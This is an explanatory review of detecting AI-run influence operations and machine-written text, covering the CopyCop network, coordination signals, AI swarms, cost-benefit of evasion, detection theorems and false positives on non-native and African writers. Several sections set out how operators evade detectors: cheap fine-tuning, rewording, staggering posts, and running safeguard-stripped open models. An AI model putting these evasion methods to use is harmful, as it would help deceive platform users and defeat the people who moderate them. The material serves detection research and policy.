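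The same kind of mistake turned up in CopyCop, a network of fake news sites described in 2025 by Insikt Group and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and used a language model to search them for leaked instructions. They found some on 50 sites, including a ten-point checklist on which the model that wrote the article had ticked off condemning President Macron and speaking well of Putin. But only about 9% of the articles contained a leak, and nobody had checked the accuracy of the search against human judgements.

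Icard and colleagues then used a text detector, RAIDAR, to test Insikt Group's claim that CopyCop ran versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. RAIDAR asks a candidate model to rewrite a text and scores how much of it survives:

score = 1 − (single-character edits / length of the longer text).

If a 2,000-character article needs 600 edits, its score is 0.7. In theory, a model changes machine text less than human text. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than they changed articles from a French newspaper group. But so did two Mistral models, which nobody had suspected, and one of these showed the largest difference. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more. The two collections also differed in style, purpose and sources, so the test only modestly supports the claim about Llama.

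As far as published accounts show, no machine-text detector discovered any of these operations, and detectors rarely played more than a supporting role. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), a study of the 2024 US election, is typical. The researchers first identified coordinated accounts from their behaviour, then ran a detector on those accounts' posts. They chose to miss some machine text to avoid flagging legitimate users, so between 87% and 97% of the detector's flags were correct on validation data.

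### Campaigns that vary their wording and timing

Language models also help operators hide coordination. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this by planting invented campaigns among up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign's 5 to 20 channels published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and one or four pushing a fictional story. The table gives the AUROC for telling campaign channels from real ones.

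| Signal | What counts as a match | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Shared links | Same link within an hour | 1.00 (link included) | About chance (no link) |
| Synchrony | Same two-minute slots more often than expected | 0.95–0.97 (posts within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (spread over six hours) |
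| Similar wording | Near-duplicate phrases within six hours | 0.86–0.93 (reworded, distinctive names) | 0.63 (only five channels) |
| Similar meaning | Close in meaning within six hours | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87–0.94 (one a day, vague claims) |

An operator can easily defeat the top three signals by rewording the posts, staggering them and leaving out the link. Comparing the posts' meanings is much harder to defeat, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Against the quiet campaigns, though, an analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, despite an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. The rest were real channels that resembled one another.

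With a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector also flagged 17% of the real channels. Among the real channels, it flagged about 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" group but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. These groups are small, so the rates are uncertain, but outlets that relay reports from the same agencies or repeat the same government's messages risk looking like a covert campaign.

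Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to go further by using AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common aim in varied words, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. They can use local slang and irregular posting times to avoid the similarities that detectors look for. Such swarms may still be rare. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that their components are emerging but that fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". Graphika's report *Cheap Tricks* describes some AI-using operations that still rely on repetitive, low-quality posts and get minimal engagement.

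A swarm's behaviour might also expose it. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models running on ordinary hardware could keep up political personas without human help, and argues that detectors can look for the personas' consistency. Detection could become harder as honest users write with AI too. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the real channels with simulated ones, all run by the same language model, the simulated channels were about 40 times as similar in meaning as the real ones, and the AUROC for similar meaning fell to about 0.6. The simulation exaggerates the effect, because real users will not all rely on one model and one set of headlines.

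Schroeder and colleagues accept that no detector will stop every swarm. They want platforms to monitor coordination continuously, under public audit, so that operators have to spend more and are more likely to be discovered.

### Private models and closed platforms

Provider logs are no help when an operator runs its own model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports that CopyCop runs Llama 3 models on its own machines, with their safeguards removed, instead of using Western AI services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of other operators who use models from several companies, so each provider sees only part of the operation. The cases OpenAI publishes are a poor guide to how common such operations are, because they include only people who used ChatGPT and got caught.

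Coordination detectors can work without the model provider's help, but they need data from the platform. Twitter used to publish archives of posts from influence operations it had removed. It ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Telegram publishes no data on removals. Platforms can still run these tests themselves, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose requiring platforms to disclose flagged accounts promptly and to give independent researchers data access that protects users' privacy.

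### Using a text detector to choose which accounts to investigate

Investigators could use a text detector to choose which accounts to examine. They would run it over many accounts, pick those with the most flagged posts, and check when each was opened, what it links to and which other accounts act with it. Pooling an account's posts gives the detector more text to classify, and a wrong flag wastes only some of an investigator's time.

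The two methods also have partly different weaknesses. If an operator copies and pastes human writing, a text detector has no machine text to detect, but the duplicates are easy to find by searching. Rewording every post with a language model removes the duplicates but produces machine text. DC Weekly switched from copying to rewording in September 2023. To evade both methods, an operator has to disguise the machine text as well or pay people to write.

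A text detector might also help with the quiet Telegram campaigns by separating channels that relay human-written agency reports from channels whose posts a model wrote. In the simulation, a simple classifier distinguished the model's posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUROC of 0.96. However, the classifier was trained on that model's output. An honest channel that uses AI to translate the news could also look just as suspicious.

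Neither method would have worked well against the staff of the Social Research Center, who wrote in good faith and in their own words. Coordination signals are also weak against a lone account that argues with one person at a time, as the Zurich accounts did, because investigators can examine only that account's history and wording.

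## Do detectors hold up against short posts and deliberate evasion?

When investigators have only an account's wording to go on, they often have to judge short posts. A standard post on X (formerly Twitter) holds 280 characters, or about 50 words, but the version of Pangram described in *Pangram 3.1* needs at least 75 words. Detectors also got their good results mostly on longer passages that nobody had tried to disguise, whereas some propagandists have the skill and motive to make their posts hard to detect.

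### Posts from a privately fine-tuned model

In *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko took the position of a reasonably capable propagandist who wants to fake grassroots support for a cause. They collected 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, a thousand on each of 11 divisive topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They then used four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open-weight Llama models) to generate 505,159 posts on the same topics. The models wrote some posts by rewording or varying a human tweet, and others from only a short description of a tweet's topic and stance. The team thinks the second method is closer to what a propagandist would do.

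The team also fine-tuned each model, which means they trained it further, on up to 2,000 tweets from 2019 on random topics. This took between ten minutes and three hours per model and cost between 3 cents and $26. The team only wanted the models to sound like Twitter users and did not try to evade detectors.

The table shows percentage accuracy on posts that GPT-4o wrote from topic descriptions. In the automated tests, humans wrote half the texts, so guessing would score 50.

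| Judge | Unmodified GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9 | 71.6 |
| Classifier trained on posts from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5 | 49.4 |
| Binoculars, with its published threshold | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Human readers | 61.2 | 53.9 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's posts were long and full of emojis and hashtags, and they rarely mentioned other users or included links. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated most of these differences from human tweets. GPTZero's accuracy then dropped to chance, and human readers did little better.

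The first row assumes that investigators have a large sample of posts they know came from the operator's own model, which they rarely will. A classifier trained on posts from unmodified GPT-4o was only 50.5% accurate on the fine-tuned model's posts. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that their methods cannot detect such posts if the operator keeps the model private. The second row supports a slightly milder conclusion, since a classifier trained on posts from a closely related model lost only about two points. However, that model was trained on the same collection of tweets and given the same prompts as the operator's, and investigators would have to guess both.

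The results also suggest that an operator must choose between text that is harder to detect and a model that can be run in private. Fine-tuned GPT-4o was the hardest model to detect, but an operator has to fine-tune it through OpenAI, which can then monitor how the account uses it. The larger Llama model, which an operator can train and run in private, was easier to detect, at 80% under the same ideal conditions. This gap may have narrowed, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2024, when the tested models date from. The study covered only English tweets and tested only one commercial detector, GPTZero. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on platforms with longer posts, such as Reddit.

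An earlier study, *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024), tested detectors on news-like posts of about 500 characters. The team assumed an attacker who could run small open-weight models, vary the prompts and settings and reword the output, but couldn't fine-tune. A trivial change to how the models sampled words undermined the zero-shot detectors. A classifier that the team trained on text from three models did much better, and also recognised posts from other models and posts disguised in ways it hadn't been trained on. But its examples of human writing were CNN articles, and it failed on articles from the BBC. The team suspects a trade-off, in which a classifier becomes hard to evade partly by fitting too closely to one kind of human text. That would be a serious flaw on a platform where millions of people write in different ways.

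### Paraphrasing, and a provider's search of its stored outputs

An operator who doesn't want to train a model can have a second model reword the first one's output. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduces a paraphraser that rewrites whole paragraphs. Rewording GPT-2's text once cut DetectGPT's true positive rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and DetectGPT caught almost none of the newer GPT-3.5's text even before it was reworded.

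Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that compares a text with a model's past outputs instead of judging how the text reads. The company that runs the model stores everything the model writes. To check a text, the company searches for the most similar stored output and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Rewording changes many of the words but keeps the content, and enough of the vocabulary usually remains for the search to find a match. With 15 million stored outputs, the search detected 97% of reworded book passages and 80% of reworded encyclopedia passages, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

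The search has several limits as a defence against covert persuasion. It caught fewer than a quarter of texts that were only 20 tokens long (about 15 words), and it worked well only on texts of about 50 tokens or more. When the store grew from 1 million outputs to 15 million, the detection rate for encyclopedia passages fell by ten percentage points, and a popular chatbot may produce millions of outputs a day. The company also has to keep its users' text, which puts their privacy at risk. Like a provider's logs, the store can't include text from operators who run their own model.

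Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found two further weaknesses in the search. It caught only about 60% of machine texts that had been reworded five times. It can also incriminate an innocent writer, as a forged watermark can. If someone asks the model to reword a text that a person wrote, the company stores the rewording, and the search can then match the original to it. The researchers produced this false match in every attempt.

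A company that investigates its own customers can usually spot this trick, because its records show whether the stored text came before or after the public post.

### Current detectors on reworded text

In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi tested nine freely available detectors on texts that the same paraphraser had reworded once. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The table gives results for six of the detectors, in per cent.

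| Detector | Machine text caught: unaltered | Reworded | With a fifth of the words replaced | Reworded human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74 | 68 | 30 | 14 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69 | 59 | 22 | 20 |
| Lastde | 41 | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | 21 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 24 | 21 | 16 | 3 |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 23 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

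Shill and Nandi write that this kind of paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors, because it raised the AUROC of five of the nine. But at a fixed threshold, all nine caught less machine text than before. Both can happen because the paraphraser leaves its own signature, which makes the scores of reworded machine texts more uniform. Fewer texts score very low, which raises AUROC, but fewer also score high enough to pass a strict threshold. A moderator who uses one threshold would notice only the drop in detection. Even so, Binoculars lost 6 points, far fewer than DetectGPT lost in 2023.

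Replacing individual words did much more damage to the zero-shot detectors, which depend on how probable each word is. It barely affected the two trained classifiers, but these had caught fewer than a quarter of the machine texts in the first place.

The choice of model mattered more than any alteration to the text. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing, on text from an older open model called MPT. An operator might therefore evade detection better by choosing a model the detector handles poorly than by rewording the output.

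Shill and Nandi's main criticism is that most such tests alter only the machine texts. Li and colleagues do this in MGTEVAL to avoid distorting the human texts. But people also put their own writing through grammar checkers and formatting tools. If only the machine texts in a test have been through such a tool, a detector can score well just by recognising the traces it leaves.

In the clearest example, Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into the machine texts only, and the log-likelihood detector's AUROC rose from 0.75 to nearly 1. When they inserted the characters into the human texts too, the AUROC was 0.58, and the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts. Across two collections of texts, altering only the machine texts seemed to improve detection in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None of these improvements remained significant when they altered the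 human texts in the same way.

Stripping invisible characters before running the detectors fully restored their accuracy. Platforms would need to do this routinely if signed text became common, because Content Credentials for plain text also consist of invisible characters, though not the kind Shill and Nandi tested.

The flags on reworded human texts are less clearly mistakes, since a model did choose the words.

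When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%, while that of the RADAR classifier rose from 24% to 74%. RADAR's rise was another misleading result, because it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length, which made it useless. Binoculars was stable at every length.

These tests used texts collected in 2024 and did not include commercial detectors. The best outside evidence on commercial detectors is still Jabarian and Imas's test, in which Pangram largely withstood the humanizer StealthGPT. Models that researchers have trained specifically to evade detectors succeed against many of them.

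### The sceptics' theorem

Sceptics argue that detectors will eventually fail even against operators who make no effort to evade them. Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into the theorem behind the ceiling on AUROC that watermark researchers also cite. It rests on the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest possible difference between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that fall in any one set. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so at every threshold

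true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The area under it is

(1 − TV)²/2 + TV × (1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

No detector that judges one text at a time can have a higher AUROC than this, however much computing power or training data it has.

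| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is more informative for a platform. At the distance that gives a near-perfect AUROC of 0.995, even an ideal detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must miss at least 9% of machine texts.

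The mathematics is sound, but the premise that TV shrinks as models improve is disputed. Sadasivan and colleagues could not measure TV for real text because there are too many possible texts. They measured it exactly for small models trained on artificial three-token sequences, and estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups. In both cases, larger models came closer to the text they had learned from. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which companies train further to be helpful and agreeable. That training can make a model's writing less like ordinary human writing even as the model becomes more capable.

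Detection results provide a better check, because the same inequality implies that TV is at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the trusted human ones, so TV for such texts was about 0.97 or more, and at that distance the theorem does not rule out reliable detection.

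For the tweets in Dawkins and colleagues' study, the classifier's accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.998 for unmodified GPT-4o but only at least 0.43 for the fine-tuned version. A better detector might reveal a larger distance. Still, the figures suggest that for now the danger comes less from general progress in AI than from operators who train a model to write like a particular group of people. The theorem also covers these fine-tuned models, since it holds for any two distributions of text.

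### Many posts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the theorem limits detection from a single text, whereas a suspicious account has usually posted many. If the texts are independent, the distance between *n* human texts and *n* machine texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. Wu and colleagues extend this result with a formula for how much text a detector needs.

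Pooling posts from one account can make a weak classifier much more accurate. Suppose a classifier labels about 69% of single posts correctly, as in the second row of Dawkins and colleagues' table, and errs equally often on human and machine posts. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 posts from the account will be right about 98% of the time, and a vote over 51 posts more than 99.8% of the time. Pooling can't help GPTZero, however, because its accuracy on single posts was no better than chance.

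Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 for one passage to 0.97 for two. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81, so the gain is probably larger than pooling passages normally achieves.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It tested detectors on deliberately disguised text, using Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and blog posts. The paper's style detector uses a neural network that places texts by the same author close together, whatever their topic, and measures how close a new text lies to 100 known examples of machine writing. On Reddit comments, its AUROC averaged 0.95 across a range of evasion techniques, against 0.70 for Binoculars and 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT.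 Even training a model specifically to evade the style detector lowered the detector's AUROC only from 0.97 to 0.96. The techniques changed how probable the words were but left much of the model's style intact.

The test's design may explain part of this success. Rivera Soto and colleagues altered only the machine texts, a practice that Shill and Nandi criticise. The style detector also had examples from the models whose text it had to detect, though the team reports that it still worked with examples from other models.

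The team then built a stronger rewriting system to find the limits of style detection. In single comments, it evaded every detector they tried, including the style detector. When they averaged scores over several texts, the differences reappeared. Comments from a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT became easy to detect with five samples, while the stronger system's Reddit comments stayed hard to detect with up to about 50. Its blog posts were easy to detect with just five, probably because the system had learned from informal Reddit comments. These figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, since they come from whichever of nine detectors did best on each batch, and investigators wouldn't know in advance which one to trust.

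Whether 50 posts are available depends on the operator. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, contrasts a Twitter bot, which keeps producing text, with a student who hands in one essay. The Zurich accounts, of which there were at most 34, resembled the bot. They posted 1,783 comments, an average of more than 50 each, and Reddit comments are longer than tweets. The fake news site DC Weekly published thousands of articles. In both cases investigators would have had plenty of text to pool.

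An operator who runs thousands of accounts that each post once or twice leaves no such record. Investigators would have to link the accounts by their behaviour before they could pool their posts. Mixing in human writing also weakens the signal. If people write half of an account's posts, a detector needs about four times as many posts, in line with Wu and colleagues' formula.

Real posts are also not independent. An account that pushes one message repeats the same phrases, so each new post adds less evidence than the last. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to this case and find that detection remains possible but takes more text. A standard statistical formula gives a sense of how much more. If every pair of posts has scores with a correlation of *r*, then *n* posts are worth only

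*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 posts are worth about nine.

The theorem treats each human text as a random draw from all human writing, but an account's posts usually come from one person. If that person's style resembles a model's, pooling more posts will make the detector more confident, wrongly, that a machine wrote them. Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging people on several texts to reduce false accusations. That should work for someone who wrote a single text that resembles a model's, but not for someone who always writes that way.

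Pooling also takes time. By the time an account has made 50 comments, 50 people have already read its arguments, so pooling helps investigators more than it helps readers.

### What evasion costs, and whom detectors catch

Evasion costs little money, and the time it takes might matter to a spammer but would hardly matter to a government. The most expensive fine-tuning in Dawkins and colleagues' study cost $26. Rivera Soto and colleagues' stronger system needs 5.6 seconds per text on one high-end graphics processor, about ten times as long as their comparison model, which evades only some detectors. At that rate, disguising 10,000 comments would take about 16 hours. The five successive rewordings that Sadasivan and colleagues used took 36 seconds for a passage of about 230 words.

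Lost quality may be a bigger drawback of rewording. When Sadasivan and colleagues reworded text repeatedly, human raters judged that about 70% of the results preserved the content well. An operator who needs accurate articles would have to find and repair the rest. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an operator can accept more damage in a social media post than in a news article.

Sounding like the target community may also make a text less persuasive. In the Zurich experiment, replies written in the style of the forum's regulars earned deltas only about half as often as generic ones. This was one experiment on one forum, and the team wasn't trying to evade detectors. If the pattern held more widely, operators who imitated a community to avoid detection would lose some influence.

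Some operators don't take even simple precautions and leave chatbot refusals and instructions in their posts and articles. Detectors work best on unedited text like this.

Catching careless operators may not achieve much. Their posts tend to attract little attention, as the generated comments in the Iranian operation did. Removing their posts also teaches them to be more careful, and they can test new posts on any detector sold to the public. A platform that keeps its own detector and scores private would at least prevent them from testing posts on that detector.

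Catching careless operators is still useful because a careless operation can also be influential. Members of the US Congress repeated a story from DC Weekly, which had published its model's notes by mistake. AI-generated posts also led OpenAI to the International Burke Institute, but OpenAI had its own records. An outside investigator would have had to start from the wording of the posts, and a detector that recognises only undisguised text could have provided that first lead.

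## Which human writers are wrongly flagged?

Operators who know about detectors can disguise machine text, but honest writers have no reason to change how they write, so a detector that mistakes a group's ordinary style for a machine's will keep flagging that group. The worry that this happens to people writing in a second language comes largely from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023).

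The Stanford team ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. The essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which is lower when a writer with a smaller vocabulary uses common words. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

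The team then had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets of essays. After it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. After it simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had chosen words in both sets, so its involvement can't explain why the flags fell in one and rose in the other. The detectors were reacting to how ordinary the words were. A student could therefore lower the risk of a false accusation by letting a chatbot edit the essay.

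The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already outdated. Besides their first language, the two groups also differed in age and in the exams they wrote for.

### Later tests on second-language writers

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. Its scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so some other feature must explain the remaining gap. Plagramme may have reacted to the conventions of exam essays, but the comparison can't show this.

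The team's main experiment was in Czech, where the perplexity pattern was reversed. Essays by 450 non-native writers had a mean surprise of 3.48 per token, against 3.19 for 450 essays by native schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical errors make it less so, and Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong. In samples of 100 essays from each group, Plagramme wrongly flagged two non-native essays and one native essay.

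Detectors built for one kind of writing can also avoid the bias. Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the American testing organisation, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate admissions. The detectors were almost 100% accurate and showed no evidence of disadvantaging non-native writers. Hao (2026), also from ETS, explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* why detection is easier in exams than in open settings. Exam questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the organisation has plenty of genuine essays to test on, whereas a forum has none of these advantages.

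Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, reports no significant bias against English learners in texts of at least 300 words, but it did find a significant difference in shorter texts, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most social media posts are well below 300 words.

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four freely available detectors on about 8,000 American school essays, half of them by English learners. The team works for the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. The paper's definitions are not entirely clear, but its recall figures appear to give the share of human texts that each detector recognised as human. The table uses that reading.

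| Test | Detector | Second-language writers flagged | Other writers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, English | Seven detectors, average | 61% | 5% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, same essays | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |
| Basu and colleagues, English | Desklib | 23% | 15% |
| Basu and colleagues, English | RADAR | 37% | 35% |
| Basu and colleagues, English | E5-small | 80% | 76% |
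| Basu and colleagues, English | ZipPy | 83% | 77% |

Desklib, RADAR and E5-small are trained classifiers, so training alone doesn't remove the gap. The last two detectors in the table flag most human writers of either kind, which matters more than the gap. Dialect had a larger effect in some cases. Desklib recognised 35% of short informal texts in standard American English as human, compared with 26% in Singaporean English and 20% in African American English.

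Pangram reports no false positives on 25,996 American student essays, including those by English learners. If the test was sound, the true rate for the whole collection is probably below about 1 in 8,700. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender distrusts this result because perfect scores often mean the evaluation was flawed, for example because the test essays were in the training data. The Brighter Side's *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* describes a study of scholarly abstracts in which the most accurate detector was also the most biased. A good overall record therefore doesn't show how a detector treats each group.

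Comparisons between groups of writers mix the effects of language with those of topic, age and genre. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this in *Style as a Confound* by comparing manuscripts by non-native academics with the same manuscripts after native-speaking editors had corrected them. The 135,389 pairs came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the team. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, 13 freely available detectors at their standard settings had false positive rates from 0% (Binoculars) to 100% (a test based on token ranks). Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Editing may therefore make a non-native writer less likely to be flagged by one detector but more likely to be flagged by another. The study had no manuscripts by native writers, so it can't show whether non-native academics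 are flagged more often than their native-speaking colleagues.

### The dispute over African writers

CNN's *The anti-AI writing police are everywhere. What are they looking for?* (2026) describes several prominent African and Caribbean writers who were suspected of using AI that year. The agents of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian writer, withdrew his debut novel, which had attracted a $2 million deal. The jury of the Goncourt, a leading French literary prize, dropped the Haitian Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien from its longlist. In October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and within a week The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost the whole winning story as AI-generated. Kundizeza and Falade deny using AI to write their work, and Falade says racial bias shaped the response.

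One argument that detectors are biased concerns schooling. In *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* (Pan-African Review, August 2026), Timi Olagunju points out that schools in former British colonies taught correctness, formal composition and structure. An American editor may find the resulting prose unnaturally polished. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' made a similar case in *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me* (2025), after a client asked for a rewrite with a more "human touch".

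If such schooling caused false flags, detectors should also flag African writing from before chatbots. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that a blogger known as Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 Pan-African Review articles from before 2024, and it flagged none. The share flagged began to rise in 2024 and was far higher in 2025 and 2026. Pangram also labelled Olagunju's own article 100% AI-generated.

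Zero flags in 150 articles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, but not with the frequent errors that the schooling argument would predict. The result would mean less if Pangram had trained on those same articles as examples of human writing. Cremieux asked Max Spero, the company's chief executive, who said it had not. Outsiders can't check this, but Pangram said in 2024 that its human training texts dated from 2021 or earlier, so they could look separately at articles from 2022 and 2023. Whitcomb tested two of his own unpublished science fiction novels, written years before ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged no part of them. Memorised training data can't explain that result, but the test covered only one writer.

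The later rise suggests that contributors began using AI, though it doesn't show whether they generated their articles or had a chatbot polish them. It's good evidence against the claim that Pangram flags African journalism in general, but it's weaker evidence about literary fiction and doesn't apply to other detectors.

Bender makes the broader charge that people use such software to make racism look objective and to hold Black authors to impossible standards of proof. The test on old articles can't settle this charge, because a detector with equal error rates for everyone will still do unequal harm if people mainly run it on Black writers' work. Other writers were also accused in 2026. CNN reports that Stony Brook University researchers estimated that AI wrote 60% of H.M. Wolfe's bestseller *Daggermouth*. Finding out whether African writers face more checks than others would require a count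 of whose work people test.

### Formulas, famous texts and formatting

Detectors tend to wrongly flag some kinds of writing, whoever the writer is. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a finding that detectors are especially likely to flag the literature review sections of academic papers, presumably because they are so formulaic. A simple word-based classifier that Al Ali and colleagues trained on Czech books and newspapers wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. In politics, formulaic writing includes press releases, petitions and model letters that campaigns give supporters to send.

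Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, a study of 1,882 Russian documents, argues that strict instructions, editorial rules and website templates push human prose towards the uniformity that detectors associate with machines. To isolate the effect of instructions, Kirichenko had the same models write on the same 45 tasks under differently worded briefs. Changing the brief lowered scores on three measures of how machine-like a text is and raised them on a fourth, a language model acting as judge. The comparison shows that a score depends on the assignment as well as on who or what wrote the text, but it used only machine texts, so it doesn't give a false positive rate for people who write to a strict brief.

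Formatting can matter as much as wording. In one of Kirichenko's examples, removing the emphasis markers left the wording untouched but changed which lines the software treated as headings. This changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human" for every model tested. Al Ali and colleagues found a similar effect in a neural classifier they had trained, which wrongly flagged 48% of essays by non-native writers and 28% of those by native schoolchildren. The apparent bias against non-native writers came from an unusual space character in the schoolchildren's files. With ordinary spaces, the classifier flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays.

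Detectors that measure predictability also misjudge texts that language models saw in training. In a 2024 test that Olagunju cites, the detector ZeroGPT rated the Declaration of Independence 97.93% AI-generated. Living authors' work can be misjudged in the same way. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. A politician's much-quoted speech could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

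### A flagged passage in an essay cleared as human

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI, based on a section of about 300 words in a year-old essay. The detector Pangram labelled the section 100% AI-written with high confidence. When deBoer entered the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labelled it 100% human-written, also with high confidence. It also labelled smaller pieces of the flagged section as human. DeBoer says no AI wrote or edited any of it.

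Context is extra evidence, so a detector can reasonably give different estimates for a passage alone and in context. But both verdicts came with high confidence, and at least one was wrong about those 300 words. DeBoer also reports getting machine passages cleared by placing them inside human text, and human passages flagged by placing them inside machine text.

The case shows how much an accuser gains by choosing the excerpt. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 300-word passages and its errors are independent. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 such passages, so the chance that at least one is flagged is

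1 − 0.995¹⁷ = 8%.

Someone who searches 100 essays by the same writer should find eight or nine flagged passages. At the 0.0041% false positive rate that Pangram claims for its newest version, the same search would have only about a 7% chance of finding any. People who post one flagged paragraph to accuse a writer rarely say how many other paragraphs they checked that were not flagged.

### When the penalty is lost reach

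A wrongly flagged writer can lose a publishing contract, and would lose some or all of their audience on a platform that uses detectors against covert persuasion. Liang and colleagues warned that detectors could exclude non-native speakers from global discourse.

The harm from false positives depends on how they are spread across writers. An average false positive rate of 1% could mean that every writer loses one post in a hundred, which is a nuisance. It could also mean that one writer in a hundred loses every post because the detector always misclassifies their style, which effectively bans them from the debate. A detector's published error rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a platform would have to count wrongful flags per writer as well as per post.

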